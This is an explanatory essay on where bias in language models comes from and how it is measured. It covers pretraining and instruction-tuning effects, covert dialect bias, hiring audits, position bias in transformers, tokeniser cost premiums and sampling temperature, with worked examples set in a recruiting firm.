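If a model shows a bias only after instruction tuning, the model may have learned the bias from the instruction data, or the tuning may have brought out something it had already learned. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, separated these explanations with a method they call cross-tuning. They took two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and Google's older T5-11B, and the instruction dataset that developers had used to tune each one. They trained both models on both datasets, using three random seeds for each pairing, which gave twelve tuned models.

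They tested the models for 32 cognitive biases, which are predictable errors in reasoning that psychologists have described in people. Most do not concern social groups, but the set includes stereotyping and favouritism towards one's own group. Each test compares a model's answer to a neutral prompt with its answer to a prompt that contains a distraction. In the anchoring test, the neutral prompt asks how much to allocate for some purpose, and the other first asks whether the amount should be more than 74%. The bias score is the difference between the two answers, scaled to run from −1 to 1.

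Each model then has a list of 32 scores, and the distance between two lists measures how differently two models behave. To find out whether models with the same pretraining resemble one another, Itzhak and colleagues used the silhouette score. For each model, let a be its average distance to the other models in its group and b its average distance to the models in the other group:

silhouette = (b − a) / max(a, b)

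The average over all models is close to 1 when the groups are tight and far apart, and close to 0 when they overlap. Grouping by pretraining gave an average of 0.104, while grouping by instruction data gave 0.028, not much above the 0.014 for random groups. Only the pretraining result was statistically significant.

Pretraining therefore mattered more than instruction data, but 0.104 is a low score. Models with the same pretraining were on average 1.18 units apart, compared with 1.33 for models with different pretraining, which leaves a lot of variation that neither grouping explains. Instruction data also had some effect. When Itzhak and colleagues compared answers scenario by scenario instead of averaging them for each bias, the scores were 0.066 for pretraining and 0.034 for instruction data, both significant.

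One result suggests that pretraining can influence the direction of a bias that appears after instruction tuning. Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. On one measure of it, the pretrained OLMo and T5 scored close to zero, at 0.04 and −0.03. After their original instruction tuning, they scored −0.32 and 0.50. Most of the cross-tuned models kept the direction associated with their pretrained model, even when they were tuned on the other model's instructions. Testing only the pretrained models would have missed the bias, and searching the instruction data would probably not have found its cause.

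OLMo and T5 differ in architecture as well as training text, so "pretraining" here covers more than the data. To save computing power, Itzhak and colleagues trained only a small set of added weights and cut one instruction dataset from 15 million examples to 350,000, and such light tuning may be less able to override pretraining. They found the same pattern in fully tuned versions of two other models, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, which answers part of this objection. But the experiment compared instruction datasets and did not test preference training, which developers can also use to suppress stereotypes.

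### Fixed sentences and free choices

Yahia and colleagues found that post-training barely changed the overall stereotype score of OLMo 2 1B on CrowS-Pairs, from 59.8% to 59.7%. Within that total, however, the gender score rose from 62.2% to 65.6% and the race score fell from 60.0% to 56.3%.

They also looked inside three small models, from the OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 families. First they added noise to the group word in a sentence, such as "Italy", which disrupted the model's preference for the stereotyped version. Then they restored the model's original internal activity at one word and one layer at a time, and measured how much of the preference came back:

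recovery = (restored preference − disrupted preference) / (original preference − disrupted preference)

A value of 1 means that the preference returned completely. Restoring activity worked best in much the same places before and after post-training. Activity copied from the pretrained model into the post-trained one, or the other way round, restored the preference about as well as the model's own activity did. Post-training evidently left the internal mechanisms behind these preferences mostly intact, at least in models of one to two billion weights.

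A larger change appeared when a model wrote freely. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak had four versions of OLMo 3 7B write short narratives about workers in 15 occupations. One version had only been pretrained, and the others came from the end of each post-training stage. Half of the 19,200 narratives came from prompts that stated the worker's gender. In the other half, the model chose the gender and a separate classifier identified it.

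The odds that a narrative was about a woman, meaning the number about women divided by the number about men, rose after every training stage. They were 2.31 times the pretrained model's odds after instruction tuning, 2.77 times after preference training and 3.14 times after training on verifiable rewards. If half of the pretrained model's workers were women, odds 3.14 times as high would raise their share to 76%. Occupation made far more difference than training stage. Compared with the odds for an artist, the odds were about eight times as high for a secretary and less than a hundredth as high for a carpenter.

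The steady rise is less certain than it appears from the three figures. Their 95% confidence intervals are wide and overlap (1.72 to 3.11, 1.65 to 4.65 and 2.14 to 4.62). The prompts also differed. The pretrained model was given the opening of a narrative, because it can only continue text, while the later versions were instructed to write one. Some of the first and largest jump may come from this difference. Among the three versions that shared a prompt, the odds rose by a factor of only 1.36 (3.14/2.31).

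The instruction data does not explain the shift either. It had only slightly more female words than male ones, and it mentioned most of the 15 occupations mainly with men, so a model that copied those associations would have shifted toward men. But the pretrained model already assumed more women than US employment figures show in nearly all of the 84 occupations from which Gadhia and colleagues chose their 15. Later training may have strengthened this tendency. The researchers did not audit the preference data, which could account for some of the later rise.

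Post-training also changed how the model wrote about people when it was told their gender. Before post-training, narratives about women varied more in content than narratives about men, by 0.23 standard deviations, but after instruction tuning they varied less, by about 0.50. Later training seems to have created this disparity, although a recruiter would notice only that the notes on female applicants were somewhat alike.

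The near-constant stereotype scores are compatible with the rise in female characters because the tests measured different things. Many of the sentence pairs, like the one about Italy, keep the group fixed and vary the description, so a general rise in the number of women a model writes about has no direct effect on them. Gadhia and colleagues instead kept the occupation fixed and left the gender open.

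Even when the two sentences in a pair differ in gender, the score shows only which one the model assigns a higher probability. The table applies the odds ratio of 3.14 to three imaginary occupations.

| Probability of a woman before | Probability after | More likely sentence |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14% | about a man, before and after |
| 45% | 72% | about a man before, about a woman after |
| 80% | 93% | about a woman, before and after |

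The share of women nearly triples in the first occupation, but the pair score does not reflect this because the more likely gender changes only in the second. A general shift towards women also makes stereotyped sentences less likely for carpenters and more likely for nurses, and these effects can cancel out in an average over many occupations. The studies used different models, with one billion and seven billion weights, so running both tests on the same checkpoints would show how much of the contrast comes from the measures.

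### Overt and covert bias

Researchers find the same gap between measures when they compare direct questions with indirect ones. They call bias overt when it appears in response to a prompt that names a group or asks openly about a stereotype, and covert when the text only hints at the group or the question seems to be about something else. The terms describe kinds of test and do not imply that a model has beliefs or conceals them.

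GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, did very well on direct questions. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, found that it correctly chose "not enough info" for 98% of ambiguous BBQ questions. They then gave it and seven other models an indirect test adapted from psychology. The model receives two names, such as Julia and Ben, and a shuffled list of words, half of them stereotypically linked to each name, and writes one of the names beside each word. The score is:

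bias = (share of Julia's words that fit the stereotype) + (share of Ben's words that fit the stereotype) − 1

If Julia gets six wedding words and one office word, and Ben gets one wedding word and six office words, the score is 6/7 + 6/7 − 1 = 0.71. An even mixture scores 0. In one reply about race, GPT-4 put "white" beside all eight pleasant words and "black" beside all eight unpleasant ones, which gives the maximum score of 1.

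The associations also appeared in the models' decisions. Bai and colleagues had GPT-4 write profiles of a Black and a White candidate, then recommend one for an executive post and the other for a secretarial post. GPT-4 was more likely to recommend the White candidate for the executive post. Across the eight models, 19 of 21 stereotypes appeared in decisions of this kind.

Both tests force the model to divide things between two people, which probably makes the bias look stronger. When Bai and colleagues asked GPT-4 about one person at a time, its answers were less biased. For example, it agreed 91% of the time that a female student should study science. The decision test also reused the stereotypes from the word lists, so some agreement between the two tests was expected. And a model has to have learned a stereotype to recognise it, so a word-association score of zero is not obviously desirable.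 Biased decisions are harder to excuse, because an AI assistant that ranks applicants for a recruiter also has to put one person ahead of another.

Dialect is a stricter test because the text never mentions race. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) gave twelve models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, texts in African American English and in standard American English, and asked about each writer. In one version of the test, the two texts had the same meaning. The models linked African American English to adjectives more negative than those in any survey of American attitudes since 1933, and matched its speakers with less prestigious jobs. But when the prompt explicitly asked about African Americans, the leading adjectives from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were all positive.

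Hofmann and colleagues tested the models on Appalachian English and deliberately garbled text, and the results did not support the explanation that the models simply marked down any dialect or non-standard writing. They concluded that training on human feedback had widened the gap between overt and covert stereotypes by making only the overt ones more favorable.

Preference training may even reinforce covert bias. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites work by Mire and colleagues in which reward models often scored text in African American English below text in White mainstream English, and were on average 4% less accurate on the African American English text. If such scores guide training, the model learns to avoid the dialect, and perhaps to treat it as a sign of poor quality.

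These models are now old, but newer ones show the same split. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) tested 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, between January and March 2026. One experiment changed only the name in a short biography, and the other changed only the dialect of a short text. The models answered yes-or-no questions about each person. The table gives the average difference in the share of "yes" answers, in percentage points.

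| Question | Black name compared with White name | African American English compared with standard English |
|---|---|---|
| Is the person hireable? | +3.1 | −30.5 |
| Is the person self-disciplined? | −6.0 | −14.8 |

All 19 models leaned towards Black names on hireability and against the dialect. Törnberg suggests that developers have corrected the bias auditors can most easily see, a lower rating for "Lakisha" than for "Emily", but not the bias triggered by less visible signals. The same names that raised hireability ratings also received negative ratings for self-discipline, which fits this account.

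The size of the dialect effect is uncertain, partly because the hireability figure comes from 15 pairs of short introductions, which Törnberg wrote by systematically adding features of the dialect. Some of the penalty may reflect an expectation that job applicants write formally, and few applicants would write a whole application in dialect. The effect could matter more for an assistant that reads interview transcripts or chat messages.

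Comparing applicants side by side can increase dialect bias. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, had three models rate 2,019 pairs of tweets with the same meaning on traits such as intelligence and politeness. The gap between dialects grew when a model saw both tweets at once, although not consistently in further tests on other Llama versions. Naming the dialect in the prompt widened the gap further. This seems to conflict with Hofmann and colleagues' finding that answers were more favourable when race was explicit, but they had asked about African Americans in general. A label on a particular piece of writing may strengthen the association with the dialect instead of prompting a careful answer about a group.

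Kondapally and colleagues also tried to remove the bias by further training the models to give each tweet in African American English the score that its standard English version had received. This narrowed the gap for several traits when the models rated tweets one at a time, but did not reliably narrow it when they rated tweets side by side. A developer who corrects an assistant's scores for individual applicants therefore cannot assume that its rankings are corrected too.

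### Over-correction in hiring

Over-correction occurs when an attempt to remove a disparity against one group creates a disparity in that group's favour. The hiring audit by Gao and colleagues appears to show this. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured White names, and it favoured men by 1.92 percentage points. Ten of the twelve later models tested on gender favoured women, and the largest gap was 5.80 points, for Claude 3 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024. Models that leaned further towards Black names also tended to lean further towards women, as one would expect if a single change in training had affected both preferences.

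The lean does not seem permanent. GPT-4o-mini, from 2024, favoured Black names by 0.61 points, but GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no clear gap on either race or gender. Gao and colleagues suggest that post-training first reproduced the bias of the pretraining text, then overcorrected, and has since moved towards neutrality.

That history is plausible, but the audit cannot confirm it because it tested only finished models, and companies changed the pretraining data, the size and much else between releases. GPT-3.5-turbo had also been through preference training, so the presence of that stage cannot explain why its successors differ from it, though a change in how OpenAI carried it out might. OLMo 3 is also a reason for doubt, since its lean towards women in narratives began before post-training. To show over-correction, a developer would have to run the same hiring test on one model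 before and after each training stage and find that the gap changed sign.

Other audits have found a preference for women. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) describes a study by Rozado in which nearly all of 22 models preferred female candidates across 70 professions. As an exception, it describes work by Sivakaminathan and Musi in which job advertisements in male-dominated fields stressed leadership and technical skill, and ChatGPT repeated this gendered framing when it assessed candidates. The wording of a job advertisement may therefore affect which gender an assistant favours.

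A model can also favor women in hiring while retaining an older stereotype about pay. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models were up to three times as likely to hire a woman as a man with the same résumé, and rated her as more qualified, but recommended lower pay. Some models recommended about 89 cents for a woman for every dollar they recommended for a man. Keita and colleagues found a smaller salary gap in the same direction. Auditors most often test hiring decisions, and developers may have trained models on those decisions without addressing pay. If a recruiter uses one assistant for both shortlists and salary suggestions, the firm has to test the two outputs separately.

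## Inductive bias: what the learner adds to its data

The machine-learning researcher at the recruiter's firm suspects that the assistant learned a convenient rule when other rules fitted its examples just as well. Every learner has to make some choice of this kind, because examples alone never determine how to treat a case that is not among them. In a survey of the subject, Gordon and desJardins quote the computer scientist Tom Mitchell's 1980 definition of a bias as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another", apart from strict consistency with the examples.

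Suppose the firm reduces each application to five yes-or-no facts. That allows 2⁵ = 32 profiles, and the firm has already decided on ten of them. There are 2²², or 4,194,304, ways to divide the other 22 into acceptances and rejections, all consistent with the ten past decisions. Half of these would accept any given new profile, so a learner that weights them equally could only guess. Real applications are free text, and nearly every one is new.

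The table shows ten past decisions that fit two simple rules equally well. One rule shortlists anyone with a bookkeeping certificate, and the other shortlists anyone with an unbroken work history.

| Applicant | Certificate | Unbroken history | Past decision | Certificate rule | History rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | yes | yes | shortlisted | shortlist | shortlist |
| 6 to 10 | no | no | rejected | reject | reject |
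| 11 | yes | no | none yet | shortlist | reject |

The rules disagree only on the eleventh applicant, and the data contain no past decision about anyone similar. Suppose 100 women and 100 men with certificates then apply, and 30 of the women and 10 of the men have had a career break. The certificate rule shortlists everyone, while the history rule shortlists 70 women and 90 men, a gap of 20 percentage points. A single past decision about someone like the eleventh applicant would have ruled out one of the rules, so the gap results from both the missing data and the learner's preference.

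*Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023) applies the same design to language models. The prompt contains labelled examples that two rules explain equally well. For instance, every positive review might be about a film and every negative one about a restaurant, so the labels could stand for sentiment or for subject. The paper then tests the model on cases where the two rules give different labels, such as a negative film review, and counts how often the model's answers match each rule.

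A preference measured in this way may come from the huge corpus the model has already learned from. What counts as inductive bias therefore depends on the stage of learning. When a pretrained model learns from ten hiring decisions, everything it brings from pretraining is inductive bias, but during pretraining itself, only the model's design and the training procedure count.

### Where the preference sits

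Developers choose most parts of a language model for speed or capability. Preferences among generalisations usually come with those choices as side effects.

| Part | Why developers choose it | Preference that can come with it |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture (how the network is wired) | Use of context, efficient training | Text in some positions counts for more |
| Training objective | Broad skill from unlabelled text | Common patterns outweigh rare ones, because the loss averages over all tokens |
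| Optimiser (the procedure that turns errors into weight changes) | Speed and stability | Some features are learned before others |
| Model size | Capability | Extra layers strengthen the pull of early text |
| Tokeniser (the program that splits text into tokens) | Short sequences | Some languages need far more tokens than others |

A few preferences are deliberate. For example, some architectures explicitly penalize distant text because nearby words are usually more relevant to the next one.

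The optimiser gets less attention than the other parts of the learner. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) reports that developers generally use a default optimiser, although different optimisers lead to different solutions. Plain gradient descent learns features one at a time, strongest first, whereas a newer optimiser called Muon learns them all at an equal rate. If an unbroken work history were the strongest signal in a firm's past hiring decisions, gradient descent would learn it first, and a model whose training ended early might rely on little else.

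Learning everything evenly has advantages and drawbacks. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) found that when some classes were much more common than others, the optimiser Muon learned the rare ones better than Adam, the usual default. This might help models learn about groups that the training text seldom mentions. But in a toy task in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, a simplified version of Muon tended not to learn representations that carried over to new cases.

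### Position bias

A model has position bias when it systematically treats the same content differently depending on where it appears in the input. This is the clearest case of inductive bias in language models because researchers can trace it to specific parts of a model's design and produce it without any skew in the data.

Nearly all current language models are transformers. In each layer of a transformer, a mechanism called attention updates every token's vector with a weighted average of token vectors. A causal mask limits this average to the token itself and the tokens before it, because a model learning to predict the next token must not have access to that token.

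The mask gives early tokens an advantage that grows with depth. Suppose an input has three tokens, and each spreads its attention evenly over itself and the tokens before it. After one layer, a third of the last token's content comes from each of the three, and half of the second token's content comes from the first. In the second layer, the last token receives the first token's content both directly and through the other two tokens, which already contain some of it. The first token's share therefore rises to 11/18, or 61%, while the second's falls to 28% and the last's to 11%.

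Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, proved that this continues to the limit. Let P(i, j) be the share of token i's content that comes from token j after t layers of attention. If the weights stay within fixed bounds, then P(i, 1) approaches 1 as t grows, and for every later token j,

P(i, j) ≤ C × (1 − (j − 1)ε)ᵗ

where C and ε are constants between 0 and 1. The share of every token except the first shrinks exponentially with depth, whatever the text says. The proof relies on the fact that standard attention never gives a visible token a weight of exactly zero, so the first token always keeps a route to all the others.

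Position encodings, which add information about token order to the attention calculation, often counteract the mask's bias towards the beginning of the text. The simplest kind subtracts a penalty m from the attention score for each token of distance. In Wu and colleagues' analysis, the combined effect of mask and penalty after t layers peaks at a distance of t/(eᵐ − 1) tokens. With m = 0.5, the peak is about 15 tokens back after 10 layers and 46 tokens back after 30. The peak therefore moves towards recent text as the penalty grows and towards the beginning as layers are added. Rotary encoding, a common alternative that rotates vectors by an angle depending on position, has a similar but much weaker effect.

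Wu and colleagues also trained small attention networks to find the label of a matching item in a list of eight. The matching item was equally likely to be in any position, so the training data favoured none of them. But the trained networks did better when the answer came early, and deeper networks showed a stronger preference. When the researchers trained networks with answers only at the beginning or end of the list, those with position encodings did worst when the answer was in the middle. Training data can therefore add to the bias or change which positions it favours.

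The theorem describes attention alone, and real models do not collapse onto the first token. Wu and colleagues noted this discrepancy as an open problem. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) explains it by residual connections, which add each layer's attention result to the token's existing vector instead of replacing it. Some of each token's own content therefore survives every layer. The table extends the three-token example, giving equal weight to the old vector and the attention result.

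| Share of the last token's content | From first token | From second | From last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention only, two layers | 61% | 28% | 11% |
| Attention only, three layers | 79% | 18% | 4% |
| With residual connections, two layers | 32% | 24% | 44% |
| With residual connections, three layers | 45% | 25% | 30% |

With residual connections, the middle token has the least influence in both cases. Herasimchyk and colleagues measured how strongly each layer mixes in attention, using ten pretrained models with 3 billion to 176 billion weights, and predicted each position's influence from these measurements. They compared the predictions with measured influence, which is how much a small change to a token's vector altered the model's output. Across 30 combinations of model and text collection, the average distance between prediction and measurement was 0.09, where zero is a perfect match,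 compared with 0.62 for predictions based on attention alone. The measured profiles were broad and often U-shaped.

The original theorem still holds under its assumptions. Herasimchyk and colleagues show that collapse returns in an infinitely deep network if the amounts of attention mixed in at each layer add up to infinity, but not if their sum is finite.

The U-shape does not depend on training. In *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (Chowdhury, 2026), a 24-layer network with random weights already had it, and removing the rotary encoding made almost no difference. This conflicts less with Wu and colleagues than it seems, because the vectors in an untrained network point in random directions, so rotating them does not change attention on average, whereas a trained network can make use of the rotation. The pretrained version of the same model kept the U-shape and added sharp peaks of influence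 at the boundaries between documents.

An untrained network has learned nothing from data, so this part of position bias must come from its design. These profiles measure how much influence each position has, which is different from how accurately the model uses the information there. Herasimchyk and colleagues leave open how far the profiles explain the well-known difficulty models have with information in the middle of long inputs. The profiles also don't show which applicants a model selects, which a recruiter needs to know.

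### From list order to a disparity

In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) tested four recent models with 210 résumés for 14 jobs. They created stronger and weaker versions of the same résumé by adding preferred qualifications or removing required ones, so they knew which version was better. When they showed two versions together, all four models chose the stronger one more often if it came second. The difference was 58% for Nemotron-3-Ultra and 45% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Both chose the stronger version less than half the time when it came first, although some of their other answers may have been ties, which the instructions allowed.

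Roy and colleagues tried all 24 possible orders of four résumés. The strongest résumé was most likely to be picked when it was listed last, and its chances fell the closer it was to the top. Theories based on the causal mask alone would suggest the opposite. Residual connections and position encodings make a preference for late entries less surprising, but the firm should measure the direction of the bias for its own model and prompt instead of assuming it.

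Position bias is unrelated to gender or ethnicity unless position correlates with group, and sorting easily creates such a correlation. Surnames beginning with certain letters are more common in some ethnic groups than in others, so an alphabetical list gives those groups different positions. A list sorted by source might put employee referrals first, and referrals may resemble the existing staff.

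A model that selects one of four equally qualified applicants might choose them with chances of 15%, 20%, 25% and 40%, from first place in the list to last. If sorting always puts two applicants from one group ahead of two from another, the groups' chances are 35% and 65%. Shuffling the list each time would give each group a 50% chance on average. A name-swap audit that presents one application at a time would not detect the effect of list order.

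To test for position bias, the firm can submit the same applicants in several orders and compare how often the top choice comes from each position. It cannot try every order of 50 applicants, since there are about 3 × 10⁶⁴. If it moves the first name to the end of the list after each run, 50 runs will put every applicant in every position once. Random orders have the advantage of also changing which applicants are next to each other.

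Labels need shuffling too. If the prompt calls the first applicant "A" and the second "B", a model's preference for the letter A will look like a preference for first place. *Towards Position-Robust Talent Recommendation via Large Language Models* (2026) separates the two by assigning the labels in a new random order for each job, so no label is tied to one position across the dataset.

Shuffling the applicants once removes the systematic link between position and group, but each applicant's result still depends partly on the position they happen to get. Averaging over several shuffled runs also reduces this chance variation. If position moves an applicant's score with a standard deviation of 10 points, averaging 25 independent runs reduces that to 2 points but takes 25 times as much computation.

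Scoring applicants one at a time avoids list order. In Roy and colleagues' tests, scores from 0 to 100 also reflected differences in qualifications better than yes-or-no decisions did. MiniMax-M3, for example, lowered a software engineer's average score from 72.0 to 59.5 when three required qualifications were missing, but in yes-or-no decisions it still shortlisted that résumé every time. But scores need a cut-off suited to the model. The cut-off that best matched a model's own yes-or-no decisions ranged from 53 to 73 across models. Position within a single long résumé may also matter, and retrievers can also favor text near the beginning of a document.

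### The tokeniser as a borderline case

A tokeniser splits text into pieces from a fixed vocabulary. Most developers build the vocabulary by starting with single bytes or characters and repeatedly merging the most common pair of neighbouring pieces in a sample of text, until the vocabulary reaches its planned size. Languages that are common in the sample get longer pieces than others. Changing the vocabulary after the language model has been trained means retraining at least part of the model.

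Researchers measure the resulting disparity with translations of the same text:

token premium = tokens in the translation / tokens in the English text

In *The Invisible Language Tax*, Serval (2026) compared seven tokenisers used by 2026 models. French needed 31% to 58% more tokens than English. On the six tokenisers for which Serval tested 124 translations, the median translation needed between 1.69 and 2.15 times as many tokens as English. For Khmer, the ratio ranged from 2.43 on Google's Gemma 3 tokeniser to 14.32 on Mistral's.

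Tokeniser design greatly affects the premium for Indian languages. Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam (2026), in *The Indic Token Tax in 2026*, tested 25 combinations of language and script. The premium for Hindi fell from 4.78 on GPT-4's tokeniser to 1.57 on the one OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o and kept for the GPT-5 family. On that newer tokeniser, the premium was still 5.01 for Odia and 13.72 for Santali. On a tokeniser from the Indian company Sarvam, it was 1.43 for Odia and 1.81 for Santali.

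Premiums also differ between models from the same company. *Measuring the Tokenization Premium* (2026) reports a premium of about 4.5 for Bengali on a Mistral tokeniser, whereas Arimbur and colleagues found 1.95 on Mistral-Nemo's tokeniser. The texts also differed, but a firm should still test the exact model it plans to use.

Providers charge by the token, so a premium raises the price of the same content. Arimbur and colleagues estimate that a customer-service bot running on GPT-4o and handling 100,000 chats a month would cost 56,640 rupees in English, 102,829 in Marathi and 283,601 in Odia. A premium also means that less content fits in the model's input. If the recruiter's assistant has room for 20,000 tokens of applications and an English application takes 1,000, it can read 20 applications in English, 12 in Hindi or 3 in Odia.

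The effect on accuracy is harder to establish. Lundin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested models on exam questions in 16 African languages in *The Token Tax*. For each of ten models in each of five subjects, they fitted a line relating accuracy to tokens per word. All 50 lines sloped downwards, but only 12 slopes remained significant after correction for the number of tests. In those 12, each extra token per word was associated with a drop in accuracy of 8 to 18.5 percentage points. Languages with many tokens per word also tend to have little training text, as they point out, so the slopes cannot show which of the two lowers accuracy.

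Serval trained tokenisers that differed only in the proportion of French in their training text. Raising the proportion from 0% to 25% cut the French premium from about 1.82 to 1.17, so much of the disparity in this experiment came from the data rather than the design. Further increases brought little benefit to French and made English less efficient.

Arnett, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities*, trained about 7,000 tokenisers, each on one of 97 languages. Even with the same amount of training text, vocabulary size and method, languages differed widely in the number of tokens they needed for the same content. Training on translations of the same text made no meaningful difference for the seven languages tested. Choosing a suitable vocabulary size for each language reduced the differences, as did letting tokens extend across spaces.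 Most tokenisers don't allow tokens to cross spaces, which affects languages differently because the same sentence has more spaces in some languages than in others.

Both sources therefore contribute. If long strings of short pieces make it harder for a model to generalise in Odia, that is inductive bias in Mitchell's sense. The term fits a higher bill less well, because billing involves no generalisation. The higher bill results from the tokeniser and the provider's decision to charge by the token, so a different pricing scheme could remove it without changing the model.

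### Holding the data fixed

Comparing models trained on identical text is the most direct way to find out what the learner adds. Such comparisons also bear on the dispute over whether bias comes only from data. But two models with the same data and design can still differ by chance, because training starts from random weights. A number called the seed determines these weights and other random steps.

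Yahia and colleagues compared ten versions of Pythia 410M, a model with 410 million weights, that differed only in their seeds. The overall CrowS-Pairs stereotype score varied by 3.94 percentage points between the highest and lowest, with a standard deviation of 1.21. The score for stereotypes about physical appearance varied by 19.44 points. This is one of the benchmark's smaller categories, so a changed preference on one sentence pair moves the score more. Even so, a developer who tested a single model could draw the wrong conclusion about it.

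Mitchell's definition, taken literally, includes the random seed, because the starting point it sets is also a basis for arriving at one generalisation instead of another. But the term "inductive bias" is more useful if it covers only tendencies that persist across seeds, and the rest is called random variation. The average score of the ten models then reflects their shared data and design, and the spread around it reflects chance. This distinction doesn't help applicants, because a firm deploys one model, and the tendencies that model acquired by chance affect everyone it assesses.

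Choosing a fairer random seed does not reliably reduce bias. The seeds that scored closest to 50% on CrowS-Pairs differed from those closest to 50% on StereoSet, and the seeds' ranking kept changing during training.

The spread can be used to roughly judge other comparisons. If one run has a standard deviation of 1.21 points, the difference between two independent runs has a standard deviation of 1.21 × √2, or about 1.7 points. A difference of less than about 3.4 points (two standard deviations) between two single models could therefore easily be chance. The seven-point drop that Yahia and colleagues found after filtering for educational value exceeds this threshold, but the changes after removing Reddit or instruction examples do not. Those models were larger, so their spread may have been different.

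Maslenkova, Christophe and colleagues (2025), in *Building Trust in Clinical LLMs*, trained three architectures (GPT-2, Llama-3 and Mistral) on each of three corpora, one medical and two drawn from general sources. They trained each of the nine models on 89 billion tokens. Using exam cases about patients in pain, they compared the probability of each drug with and without a mention of the patient's ethnicity, gender or age in the prompt. Each group's score was the number of drugs that became significantly more likely minus the number that became significantly less likely.

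Models trained on the medical corpus tended to over-prescribe painkillers for Black patients, while those trained on other corpora tended to under-prescribe them, especially drugs other than opioids. But models trained on the same corpus also differed. When trained on the general web corpus FineWeb, the GPT-2 and Mistral models under-prescribed opioids for Middle Eastern or North African patients, while the Llama-3 model over-prescribed them for every ethnic group except Asian patients.

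The three FineWeb models shared their text and tokeniser, so neither can explain the disagreement. It could come from architecture or from chance, since each combination of architecture and corpus had only one model, and the seed results show how much single models can vary. The architectures also differed slightly in size, and Maslenkova and colleagues do not identify which feature might be responsible. Comparisons between corpora are weakened further because each corpus had its own tokeniser. All nine models were tiny, with 124 million to 179 million weights, and the researchers suspect that some of these sensitivities would shrink in larger ones. Training five seeds of each combination would take 45 models instead of nine, which is feasible at this size and would show whether the Llama-3 result comes from the architecture or from one run.

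## Disparities larger than the data's, or absent from it

The data engineer at the recruiter's firm believes that a model is biased only because its data are. This cannot be true of every bias, since even an untrained network favours some positions in its input. But the engineer can limit the claim to disparities between groups of people, where it is more plausible. It then rests on two premises:

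1. A model learns how to treat groups from its training data and from nothing else.
2. It reproduces what it has learned at the same strength.

The usual remedy, cleaner data, needs a third premise:

3. Developers can find the relevant patterns in the data and correct them.

### The dispute of 2020

A public quarrel in June 2020 made this argument well known. PULSE, a program that generates a sharp image of a face from a blurred one, had turned a blurred photograph of Barack Obama into a picture of a White man. VentureBeat reported that it also gave White features to Asian women. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner at Facebook, wrote on Twitter that "ML systems are biased when data is biased". He said that the network had learned from pictures of mostly White people, and that the same system trained on pictures from Senegal would make everyone look African.

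Timnit Gebru, a researcher on AI ethics, replied, "You can't just reduce harms to dataset bias." In a workshop talk quoted by Last Week in AI, she said, "Fairness is not just about data sets, and it's not just about math." She said it was also about society, and that engineers could not shy away from this.

LeCun answered that he had never written "only". The Gradient, which collected the exchange, reproduced his list of five causes of societal bias: the data, the features, the architecture, the objective and how people deploy the system. He set aside inductive bias in the theoretical sense. He still held that data had become the primary source, because modern networks learn features from raw input, whereas engineers used to design them by hand.

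LeCun's Senegal example changes the data and keeps the system the same, so it is a sound test of whether the data matter but cannot show whether the system matters too.

In *Moving beyond "algorithmic bias is a data problem"* (2021), Sara Hooker argued that real data are messy and that developers cannot anticipate every feature that will cause bias. According to *Bias in the Machine?*, Hooker holds that a data fix can succeed only if developers know in advance which sensitive attributes lead to harm and have complete, reliable labels for them. A developer of hiring software could balance the numbers of men and women in the data, but it would be harder to do the same for people who have cared for a sick parent, because few application records include that information.

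Hooker therefore wants designers to examine their own choices, such as how long to train a model and whether to use differential privacy, a technique that limits the influence of any single record. Both can change a model's accuracy for groups that are rare in the data. A small group has few records, so limiting each record's influence can keep the model from learning much about that group. In the Pythia model that Patel and colleagues tested, stopping training earlier would have nearly closed the gender gap.

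These points weaken the first premise and weaken the third more. The corpus comparisons by Yahia and colleagues are also evidence against easy fixes, since most of their changes to the training text moved the stereotype score by only a few points. But the corpora may have shared the same stereotypes, so the small changes in score do not show that data have little influence.

### Amplification

The second premise fails when a model's output is more skewed than its data. This can happen even if the model has learned the data perfectly, because a program still has to choose words from the model's probabilities. Most programs have a setting for this called temperature, written T, which rescales the probabilities before each choice:

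odds after = (odds before)^(1/T)

Suppose the training text refers to people in some trade as "he" 70% of the time, and the model has learned this figure exactly. The odds of "he" are 0.7/0.3, or 2.33. Sampling at a temperature of 0.5 squares the odds to 5.44, which raises the probability of "he" to 84.5%. Greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely word, produces "he" every time.

| Setting | Learned share of "he": 30% | 70% | 95% |
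|---|---|---|---|
| T = 1 | 30% | 70% | 95% |
| T = 0.7 | 23% | 77% | 98.5% |
| T = 0.5 | 15.5% | 84.5% | 99.7% |
| Greedy | 0% | 100% | 100% |

Greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable output, can greatly widen disparities in hiring decisions. A firm might choose it so that the same application always gets the same answer. If the model gives "yes" a probability of 55% for every applicant in one group and 45% for every applicant in an equally qualified second group, greedy decoding accepts everyone in the first and nobody in the second, widening the gap from 10 percentage points to 100.

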